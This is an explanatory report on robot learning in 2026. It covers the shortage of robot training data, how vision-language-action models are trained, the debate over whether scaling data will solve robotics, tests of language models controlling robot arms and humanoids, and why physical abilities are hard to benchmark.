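Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Tedrake runs Walden Robotics, a Toyota spin-out that has raised $300 million to sell factory robots with learned control, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. His business is worth more if existing hardware only needs better software. He and Kuindersma also led a joint project between their former employers, announced in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. Parada's employer develops vision-language-action models (VLAs). Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots and complains that investors ask why he isn't building humanoids. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but teleoperation experiments are better evidence than their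 opinions.

Operators struggle when they cannot feel what the robot touches, as the expert operators did at DoorMan's doors. In *Exo-ViHa* (2025), people wiping a whiteboard by remote control pressed too hard or missed the board, and the job took nearly twice as long. In *DexEXO* (2026), which tested 14 students, remote control did worse overall than two devices worn on the hand and failed completely at one task, partly for lack of force feedback. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) found that people worked faster and more successfully with the robot hand attached to their own arm than when controlling it from a distance. However, wearing the hand changes the operator's view and reach, so force feedback is only one possible explanation.

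*Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, in which people flipped boxes through a robot using the same wearable controls, with and without motors that let them feel the robot's joint torques. With that feedback, they flipped 3.3 times as many boxes a minute and reached 71% of the speed of people using their own hands, which implies about a fifth of human speed without it. The 71% supports Tedrake's position, because it shows that the robot's arms could work fast. But the operators had human brains in both conditions, and they lost most of that speed without the feedback.

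## Training data for robots

Robots are short of every kind of training data, not only force and touch readings. Language models had a head start because people had already written an enormous amount of text for other reasons. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, so any page of text provides both the input and the correct answer.

Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and that the largest models now train on tens of trillions. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed.

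Training a robot requires recordings that pair sensor readings with the movement that followed, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to make them. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) points out that copying existing text costs almost nothing, while each new hour of robot data takes an hour to record, requires electricity and supervision, and wears down the machine.

### The 100,000-year data gap

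The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. Citing a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, he wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both pictures and words. The largest dataset collected by teleoperation amounted to about one year. At that rate, Goldberg concluded, robots would have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

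For text alone, the figure is easy to check. A leading language model trains on roughly 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so that makes 11.25 trillion words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through

240 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 126 million words a year

and would need about 89,000 years.

Collections of movement data have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of recordings of people at work, from an internal collection of one million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of human movements made with hand-held grippers. The Chinese model Riemann-1.0 used 232,000 hours, and its makers aimed to have a million by the end of 2026 (QbitAI, 2026, *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了*). For comparison, *How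 can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* puts the robot data behind Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, at about 10,000 hours.

| Collection | Whose movements | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi | People holding grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Robots sorting packages | 193,000 | 22 |
| Riemann-1.0 | Not specified | 232,000 | 26 |
| NVIDIA | People | 1,000,000 | 114 |

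The text would still take almost 800 times as long to read as NVIDIA's whole collection took to record. It would take about 4,000 times as long as the recordings from Ambi, a company that Goldberg co-founded.

### Why hours are a poor unit

An hour of reading and an hour of robot motion are hard to compare. A person reads about 14,400 words in an hour, or about 19,200 tokens. A robot with two seven-joint arms and two grippers needs 16 numbers for each command. At 50 commands a second, that is 2.88 million numbers an hour, 150 times the number of tokens in an hour of reading. If one number counted as much as one token, 600 years of robot data, rather than 89,000, would match the text.

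That comparison is too generous to robots, because each command is nearly the same as the one before it and adds little. Whole hours of data can also be nearly worthless. In Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, says that a machine may learn almost nothing from travelling 100 kilometres along an empty road at midday, while a single plastic bag at a busy market crossing may reveal that its laser scanner and cameras give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. He adds that many of the industry's targets for hours of data were converted from language models' token counts, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute these conversions.

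The totals also depend on how people count. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a project that turned 1,933 hours of human video into 24,808 hours of robot movements, nearly 13 times as many.

Goldberg's gap is also based on how much data language models used, and robots may need a different amount. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report republished, he said robots would need much more data than language models because training them is more complex. But children learn to talk and to pick up a glass within a few years, so neither skill requires 100,000 years of experience in principle. Current training methods need far more examples than a child does, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

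### How a vision-language-action model learns

A VLA needs less robot data because it starts from a model that has already learned from the internet. One example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The company started with the version of Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 that has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Such a model can already connect the word "fridge" with a picture of one. The company then added a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", to produce movements.

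The combined model then trains on recordings of robots at work. These contain camera images, joint positions and the commands that the robot carried out. Training adjusts the parameters θ to

maximise E[log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)]

Here o_{t−T:t} is what the robot has recently observed up to time t, C_t is the prompt, and a_{t:t+H} is the series of commands that came next in the recording. E is the average over all the recordings. The average is highest when the model gives a high probability to the commands that the robot carried out. The model learns to predict the robot's next movements in the same way that a language model learns to predict the next word.

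The model predicts a short chunk of commands at once. If the robot takes 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 covers one second. Often the robot carries out only the first part of a chunk, then takes new pictures, and the model predicts again. Chunks give a large, slow network time to calculate, but if a glass slips partway through a chunk, the model cannot respond until the next one.

Predicting an average movement would be a mistake. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half pass it on the right, the average path goes straight through the cup. The action expert avoids this with flow matching, the process that turns random numbers into a movement. In its common form, training mixes a recorded command a with a random number ε:

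x = (1 − s)·ε + s·a

For any s between 0 and 1, the network learns to estimate the difference a − ε from the mixture and the robot's observations. If ε is 0.9 and a is 0.3, the difference is −0.6. On the robot, the process starts from a new random number and moves it in, say, ten small steps, each in the direction the network estimates. Some starting numbers lead to the left path and others to the right, but few lead to the middle.

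Physical Intelligence's earlier models received only a short description of the task as a prompt. The prompt for π0.7 can also include the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures, generated by another AI model, of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. It can also include labels for how fast and how well the robot worked in a recording. People score the quality from 1 to 5 and mark mistakes.

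These labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. The labels make more of the scarce data usable, because a project that trains only on good demonstrations has to discard the rest.

Ai and colleagues report that the model π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot they had no laundry recordings for. It did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling that robot. A person could also talk the model through a new job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The researchers used these spoken instructions to train a version that chose the steps itself.

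### Fine-tuning and practice

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job by continuing its training on a smaller set of recordings from one robot and one task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which companies upload their own recordings and get access to an adapted model. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that its smallest VLA could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

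A robot that only copies people also copies their hesitations, and may never see how to recover from mistakes that people don't make. Reinforcement learning from its own attempts can help with both problems. DoorMan practised this way in simulation, but on a real robot each attempt takes time and can break something, and a person or a program has to judge the result. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a faster method of reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns as it practises, using a signal extracted from the VLA.

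Practice by one model can also help another. The training data for π0.7 included attempts by earlier, specialised models that had improved through reinforcement learning. Ai and colleagues say that π0.7 then operated an espresso machine as well as those models did, without extra training on that task.

### Where robot data come from

| Source | What it records | What it lacks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
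| Teleoperation | A real robot's camera images, joint positions and commands | Usually, any sense of touch for the operator | A robot and a person for every hour |
| Hand-held or wearable grippers | The gripper's path and opening, and the view from its camera | The robot's joints and their limits, and usually force | A person's time and a fairly cheap device |
| Human video | Hands, objects and the order of steps | Forces, touch and the robot's own body | Little for existing video, more for new recordings with hand tracking |
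| Simulation | Everything the simulator calculates, including forces | Accurate contact and friction | Computing time, and work to build the scenes |
| Deployed robots | Real results, including rare failures | Variety beyond the job | A robot good enough to sell, after which customers pay |

Teleoperation records movements the robot has actually made, so they are within its physical abilities. But Potter says that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Equipment has become cheaper. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes more than 3,500 hours of recordings on 195 tasks from a two-armed station that costs $8,000. A guess on the blog Live in the Future puts the cost of an operator in Shanghai at $6 an hour.

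At these prices, 100,000 years looks much less daunting. The 89,000 years of reading come to about 780 million hours, which about 13,400 stations could record in ten years by running 16 hours a day. The stations would cost a little over $100 million and the operators about $4.7 billion, not counting repairs. If only a fifth of the recordings were useful, the total would be five times as much, which a large technology company could still afford. Filling so many hours with different objects, rooms and tasks would be harder, because stations in a warehouse would mostly record the same tables.

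Hand-held grippers are easier to take to new places than robots. Xiaomi's gripper recordings came from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. There were too many recordings to label by hand, so an AI model wrote the descriptions. For the next stage of training, Xiaomi still collected over 7,200 hours with its own robots in real homes, about one hour for every 14 recorded with the grippers.

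Video of people is the largest potential source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. But a flat picture does not show exactly how the fingers move in three dimensions, and he did not expect anyone to solve this problem in the foreseeable future. Companies such as NVIDIA have partly avoided it by recording new videos with head-mounted cameras and hand tracking. Software can then convert the tracked movements to suit a particular robot.

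HumanEgo, a system from the University of Maryland, reached an average success rate of 92.5% on four real tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task. With 15 minutes, it reached 75%. UMIACS, the university's computing institute, says the system outperformed training on teleoperation data collected in the same amount of time by 41%. People work faster with their own hands than through a robot, so they can probably record more examples in half an hour. Four tasks are too few to show that these results hold generally.

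Simulation can multiply human demonstrations. For *RoboCasa365* (2026), people controlled a simulated robot through each task 100 times. For 60 of the tasks, software then turned those 100 demonstrations into 10,000. But Goldberg warns that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

His view that simulation is unreliable for manipulation is starting to look dated. A few months after his article appeared, DoorMan was able to open real doors after training entirely in simulation. Docca (2026) writes in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. This is the account of NVIDIA, which develops simulation software for robots.

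Deployed robots have already produced far more data than π0's 10,000 hours. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages for paying customers, or about seven seconds per package. Goldberg says the machines drop a package a few times an hour. If "a few" means three, they fail about once in 170 packages. Every failure adds a useful example, but all the data comes from handling packages.

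### The Toyota comparison

Tedrake worked on one of the most careful tests of whether training on many tasks helps a robot do a single task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained general policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and included public data. The team then fine-tuned the policies on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

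The comparison used 1,800 trials on real robots and about 47,000 in simulation. The real trials were blind and in random order, so that the testers' hopes could not affect the results. Each policy attempted each task 50 times on real robots under each set of conditions. That is a lot for robotics, but if a policy succeeds half the time, 50 attempts still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

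On tasks that were also in the general training data, the fine-tuned policies did better overall than single-task policies, both in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, their advantage was statistically clear in three of 16 tasks under familiar conditions and in ten when the team changed the conditions. On real robots, it was clear in two of three tasks under familiar conditions and two of five under changed ones. The fine-tuned policies could also match single-task policies with fewer demonstrations of the task.

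Without fine-tuning, the general policies did worse than single-task ones in three of eight real-world comparisons, with no statistically significant difference in the other five. Fine-tuning sometimes made results worse. One fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time at turning a cup upside down in simulation, because the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. After the tests, the team found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have made the general policies look worse than they should.

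The results are good evidence that broad training helps a robot learn a particular job and cope with changes. They don't support the claim that a general policy works well without further training, though π0.7 has since come closer to that. The Toyota policies used little data by 2026 standards, so the next question is how much more data would help.

### Does more data keep helping?

Several tests in 2026 found steady gains from more data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained separate models on four amounts of data and tested them in situations outside the training data. On one of its two robots, the success rate rose each time:

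| Hours of training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

Skills also carried over between robots. The largest model flipped objects successfully 20% of the time on the second robot, with only 1.2 hours of flipping data from that robot. The researchers did not hold computation constant, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

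In the table, each doubling of the data from 300 to 30,000 hours added about four percentage points to the success rate. At that pace, reaching 90% through more data alone would take about 75 million hours, or 8,600 years of data. But over the table's last step, each doubling added 6.5 points, and at that pace four million hours, or about 460 years, would be enough. Neither number is a forecast, because success rates may not rise by a constant amount with each doubling. The two estimates are so far apart that the existing tests give little indication of how much data robots need.

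*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) is a better-controlled test because only the amount of human video differed between versions, from none to 7,831 hours. The robot data, number of training steps and demonstrations of the final tasks stayed the same. Success improved with every increase in video and had not levelled off at 7,831 hours. Each version had only 20 attempts at each of four tasks, so the upward trend is more reliable than the size of any single gain. NVIDIA likewise reports that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video more than doubled average task completion.

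Gains from more data can be slow. In *IronMind* (2026), the error in predicted movements kept falling as the training data grew 40-fold, from 250 to 10,000 hours, but the average error in how far the fingers should open fell only from 20 to 16 millimetres. An error of 16 millimetres is enough to miss or crush many small objects. However, these were predictions on recorded examples, and a real robot could correct some of its errors as it moved.

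There is less evidence on whether more varied homes help independently of more hours. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) combined teleoperation with hand-held gripper recordings from diverse homes, and success rose steadily with the amount of data. But more hours usually also bring more kitchens and objects, so the result does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of hours. A cleaner test would keep the hours fixed and change only the number of homes.

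### The dispute over scale

In May 2025, six roboticists debated in Atlanta whether data will solve robotics. Their arguments appeared in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Tedrake argued that it will. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that his main example was a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers previously had to program.

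He has since called for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, similar to the approach used for ChatGPT. His position is less extreme than the debate's title suggests, because he said that robots would probably need both data and models of physics, and that they would need sensors for force and touch.

Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL took the opposing view, arguing that real-world data are scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. A system that learns from more and more examples, with no underlying structure, could still fail on the next unfamiliar case. The Toyota results count somewhat against her argument, since broad training helped most when conditions changed, but they don't rule out failures in stranger conditions than the team tested.

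Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually beat hand-built engineering, but he thinks it will take longer than others expect and doubts that investors will wait long enough. He wants companies to combine learned models with classical methods, such as inverse kinematics and motion planning, because engineers can test and repair each part separately. A robot built this way could become reliable enough to sell within a few years. It would then collect data as it worked and gradually take on similar tasks, as Ambi's robots have moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

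Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but Ambi's 22 years of data show that it can work. It is less clear how a robot that has learned to handle packages would learn to handle greasy pans. The method also depends on regular customers, and there is no daily paid work for a robot in a wrecked nuclear plant. For such places, one speaker in Huxiu's discussion thought simulation might be the only source of data that can grow.

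Frank Park told Quanta Magazine that the VLA design is "just all wrong" and "doomed to fail" because it does not learn force and acceleration at a basic level. Experiments by Parés-Morlans and colleagues partly support his diagnosis, since a VLA did better on contact tasks when it was given force readings. But they added the readings to an existing VLA without replacing its design.

The choice of design may also matter less than Park believes. In the Huxiu discussion, a participant from the robot company Qianxun said that, with enough data, VLAs performed about as well as world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. But neither is the design Park wants, so the comparison does not test his proposal directly.

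Tedrake's position has the most experimental support of the three, because success has risen with more data in repeated tests. Goldberg's doubt about the timing is still reasonable, since a model with 30,000 hours of data failed more than half the time in unfamiliar situations. Park would need to show that a different design learns more from the same recordings, and there is little evidence of that so far.

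## What happens when a language model controls a robot

Another way to deal with the shortage of robot data is to have a model that has already learned from text and pictures control the robot. In July 2026 Anthropic published a broad test of this idea, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), and the results were mostly poor. By November, newer models with better connecting software could control robot arms quite reliably, though very slowly. Humanoids still needed separate software to keep their balance.

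### Several bodies, several kinds of control

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies. In simulation, the models controlled simple devices such as a pendulum, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a seven-joint arm. Some also controlled a real Go2. The researchers compared four kinds of control:

- **Direct control:** the model chose every motor force or small hand movement.
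- **Written controller:** the model wrote a Python program, which then ran by itself.
- **Training:** the model designed a reward and trained a new policy by reinforcement learning.
- **Policy control:** the model sent commands, such as a walking speed and direction, to a policy that someone had already trained.

The kind of control affected the results as much as the choice of model did:

| Task | What the model controlled | Best result |
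|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: stand up from the floor | Its joints | No success by any model |
| Quadruped: keep its balance | Its motors, through a written controller | Nearly two seconds |
| Arm: kitchen-style tasks | Each small hand movement | 5.5% of tasks completed |
| Quadruped: eleven navigation tasks | A trained walking policy | 54 points out of 100 |

The arm tasks included putting a plate on a stove. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models were better than older ones at the early steps of reaching and touching the right object. The quadruped lost its balance easily, and Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand in the attempts that started with it on its back.

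### Slow responses were not the only problem

To control a legged robot's motors directly, a model would need to make about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Even without extra reasoning, the models made only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Balance errors double about every 0.22 seconds. In the 2.5 seconds that the faster models needed for one decision, a one-millimetre error would grow about 2,500-fold, and the robot would fall long before the next command.

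Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each action. One minute of standing takes 4,980 decisions at that rate, which would mean waiting three and a half to seven hours for the model. Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid off the floor. Written controllers, which run without waiting for the model, also failed. The models could not work out how to coordinate 29 joints, so faster responses alone would not have solved the problem.

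Delay is a weak explanation for the arm's low success rate. The simulator kept running while the arm waited, but an arm fixed in place does not fall over during a delay.

Extra reasoning time mostly made little difference, and on some simple control tasks newer models did worse with it. But it helped GPT-5.4 control legged robots, and Mythos Preview's navigation score rose from 40 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54 at its highest.

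### Losing track of position

A cursor improved the arm's performance much more than extra reasoning did. The model could move this cursor, a red X, around the picture from the gripper's camera to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Depth maps and labelled outlines contained similar information but made little difference. So the model often had a workable plan but could not get an exact position from the picture.

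The models showed a similar weakness in navigation. Telling them the robot's heading in degrees improved the score of every model in every setting tested. In another task, models received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all the movement commands in advance. They improved with a few practice runs, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs.

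On the real Go2, no model completed a loop of an office corridor. Some missed an opening as they passed it, or continued as though they had already turned. Opus 4.6 misjudged a bin as out of the way because it was left of a mark on the screen, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a table's reflection in a glass door, and people had to stop the robot.

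### Supervising a trained policy

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it, much as a human operator in the 2015 challenge might approve a robot's plan.

On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, pairing a language model with MolmoAct worked much better than direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced too many good movements. On three new tasks, MolmoAct alone always failed, but several of the newer models sometimes succeeded with its help. Each model had only 36 attempts at those tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

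*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a larger benefit from supervision. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, supervised the VLA π0.5 on a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo:

| Who controlled the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra set goals, π0.5 moved without checks | 5.8% |
| Astra reviewed every movement | 23.6% |
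| Astra reviewed four movements at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra reviewed movements, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% |

The notes came from Astra's study of recorded demonstrations and included example movements and reusable code. Setting goals for π0.5 did not help, so the improvement came from checking its movements.

This does not prove that Astra is a better supervisor than the July models. π0.5 failed 93% of the time on its own, so Astra had few good movements to disrupt. MolmoAct was much more competent on its familiar tasks, so overriding it was more likely to do harm. A language model seems most useful as a supervisor when the VLA cannot do the task well on its own.

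### Programs and building blocks

A model can also control an arm by writing programs, so the commands available to it matter a great deal. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each task in each condition. Some programs could use commands that people had designed, such as one that returns a good grasp for "red cube". Without that command, a program has to find the cube's outline in the image, calculate its position from depth readings, choose a grasp and convert it into joint angles.

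The models' success rate rose steadily as the researchers supplied more building blocks. The researchers' own programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched them when it had only basic commands and one chance to write its program.

The researchers then built CaP-Agent0, which lets models check the result and write more code. It combines several candidate programs and has nine helper functions, which the team extracted from models' earlier successful programs. Using basic commands, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. It also did well on two tasks in a simulated home, with 25 attempts at each:

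| Task | One program, basic commands | CaP-Agent0 | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a radio | 24% | 56% | 36% |
| Pick up a soda can | 32% | 72% | 72% |

The model could therefore achieve much of what the building blocks had provided through its own repeated attempts. By November, the strongest models did better without ready-made skills. When Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple gave 13 models optional routines for grasping and placing, the success rates of the six weakest models rose by up to 17.6 percentage points, but those of the four strongest fell by up to 7.5. A grasping routine retries by itself and returns only whether it succeeded, so a strong model can't see mistakes it could have corrected.

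### Much better control of arms

In Apple's system, the model writes code that reads the cameras and moves the gripper along a planned path. The model then checks the result and writes more code. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 82.8%. The best vision-language-action model on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored 49.2%. On tasks from another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, Apple's system succeeded in 95.2% of attempts and CaP-Agent0 in 18.2%.

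Better models explain part of this improvement. Opus 4.5, which was also in the July study, reached only 35.2% on RoboLab-120 with Apple's software. The software also matters a great deal. On 30 of the tasks, Apple's software scored 84.7% with Opus 5.5, while a rival system called Astranomy scored 25.3% with the same model.

In Astranomy, the model chooses one small hand movement at a time and cannot run code, much as with the direct arm control in July. Those models may therefore have been able to do more with an arm than their July scores showed. Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the software, but the 59-point gap between the two systems is larger than the 48-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5.

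The results carried over to real arms. Across twelve tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, and 30 for π0.5. The comparison slightly favoured Opus because it could clear a safety stop and carry on, whereas a stop ended the other models' attempts. Without that advantage, Opus still succeeded 94 times. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) also had a general-purpose model control a real robot, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups.

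Models have become much better at using images. In March, Fu and colleagues found that adding raw images made results worse, while written descriptions of the scene helped. In July, the newer Claude models did slightly better with images than with descriptions. In November, replacing the images with text cut Opus 5.5's success rate from 75.8% to 36.8%. The tasks differed, but the trend is consistent. *Embo-Harness* (2026) also finds that spatial perception is central to how well these models control robots.

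When Opus 5.5 had no depth readings or exact camera positions, it calculated where objects were by comparing views from several angles. Its success rate fell by only seven points, though it needed about 50% more model calls. The success rate of Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fell from 51.6% to 10.7%. Extra reasoning, which had done little in July, now helped all 13 models, by as much as 17 points.

### Plugging in a charger

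Contact is still difficult for a model that controls each movement itself. On real robots, GPT-6 Astra completed 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that Opus 5.5, controlling two simulated arms, was good at deciding what to do but "executes contact poorly". That study used only one scene per set-up, and the model caused fewer than half of the failures.

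*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes a more successful approach, in which Opus 5.5 develops a program that the robot later runs without the model. The finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 real attempts at eight tasks. The charger program succeeded in all 30 attempts, taking 1.65 minutes on average.

During development, Opus could test its program on the real robot, with people resetting the scene up to ten times. It could also ask for advice, for demonstrations in which a person moved the robot's arms by hand, or for time in a simulator. The researchers compared different kinds of help on the charger task:

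| Help during development | Success in 30 real attempts |
|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 73.3% |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 86.7% |
| The same advice and demonstrations, all given at the start | 53.3% |
| Advice, demonstrations and simulation on request | 100% |
| Demonstrations at the start, then practice only in simulation | 0% |

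Each condition had only one development run, so luck may explain some of the differences. But the zero on the real robot, where the program never grasped the plug, has a plausible cause. The simulated images were too clean, and the simulator left out the real depth sensor's blind spots at close range.

So a language model can solve a delicate contact task if it has time to experiment first. The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop, somewhat longer than Calvert needed to adapt a humanoid's program to a new door. The researchers have not yet tested how well these programs work under new conditions.

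Practice can also help without demonstrations. In simulation, Bagherieh and colleagues let Opus 5.5 practise each of RoboDojo's 42 two-armed tasks up to 48 times and keep notes and code. Its only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. On new layouts of the same tasks, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%.

### A world that does not wait

Simulators are usually paused while the model computes, but in a real kitchen things keep happening. With ten times the usual number of steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, roughly three times its score under the normal limit. The normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

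*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes a simulated home in which time keeps running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. In another run, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it moved fruit. These two examples do not show how often such failures happen.

Retrying is also riskier on real hardware. One robot had to stop after repeated attempts to grasp something heated a finger joint to 62 °C. A related limit of Apple's system is that the model cannot change a movement once it has started.

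### Humanoids with ready-made skills

Recent humanoid projects leave fast control to software other than the language model. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford and Caltech project, connected GPT-6 Astra to a real Unitree G1 with ready-made skills for walking, picking, placing and opening drawers. Astra chooses which skill to use and where to use it. Each skill reports its result, so Astra can change its plan if something fails.

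The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, recording video, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra used these recordings to build a 3D model of the room, which let it locate things that were out of view. In one demonstration, a person asked for some medicine without saying where it was. The robot found the right drawer from its stored pictures, opened it with its right hand and brought the medicine. In another, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. The demonstrations show that Astra can plan a long chore for a humanoid, but two are far too few to show how reliably it does so.

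Other projects divide the work in a similar way. In *ATLAS* (2026), Opus 5.5 directs a G1 through a trained whole-body controller to carry a box and write on a whiteboard. In *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marks a destination on a stored map, other software plans a path, and the manufacturer's walking controller moves the G1. The stored map also makes up for the poor position tracking of the July models. That weakness remains, since Astra succeeded in only 9 of 23 navigation and search attempts with a real wheeled robot.

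In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra directly controlled the arm joints of a real G1 robot and succeeded in two of three attempts to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else. Each attempt took more than an hour, about 90% of it spent waiting for the model. For walking, Astra only sent speed commands to the robot's own controller, and all three attempts succeeded.

These projects do not test whether newer models could make a humanoid stand up by controlling its joints. Every model in the July study failed to do this, and the newest of them were Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have since done much better with arms, but that is weak evidence that they could balance a humanoid. Apple's arm tests covered 13 models but not Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

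## How physical ability is tested, and what robots do reliably in 2026

Apple ran 108 real trials of Opus 5.5 on robot arms, which is a large number for a robotics test but very small for a language model test. The trials took nearly five minutes each, or about eight hours in total. A reasoning model can answer thousands of questions in that time, and another laboratory can later give it exactly the same questions.

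Robot tests are hard to repeat exactly. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a slightly different position or a change in the light alters the test. Someone also has to watch the robot in case it breaks something. *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that repeated tests on hardware can rank the same policies in different orders, and proposes moving much of the testing into a simulator matched to the real scene. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that large-scale simulation isn't cheap either.

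Laboratories also use different robots, and the software underneath a policy affects its score, a problem reflected in the title of *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026). In *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two policies to work with each of five whole-body controllers on a simulated humanoid. The controller with the highest success rate did not always move the robot best. In one combination, the robot fell during about 23% of the attempts that counted as successes.

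Companies mostly publish videos, which are worse evidence than small trials. Newman warns that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts. The scene may be chosen to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and cuts may hide the failures. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Some makers speed up their videos, so viewers can't tell how slow the robot is.

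### From the laboratory to DARPA's course

Practising on copies of the course did not fully prepare the DRC teams for the real one. Atkeson and colleagues report that behaviours which had worked perfectly in their laboratories failed or became erratic on an "identical" set-up at a DARPA site.

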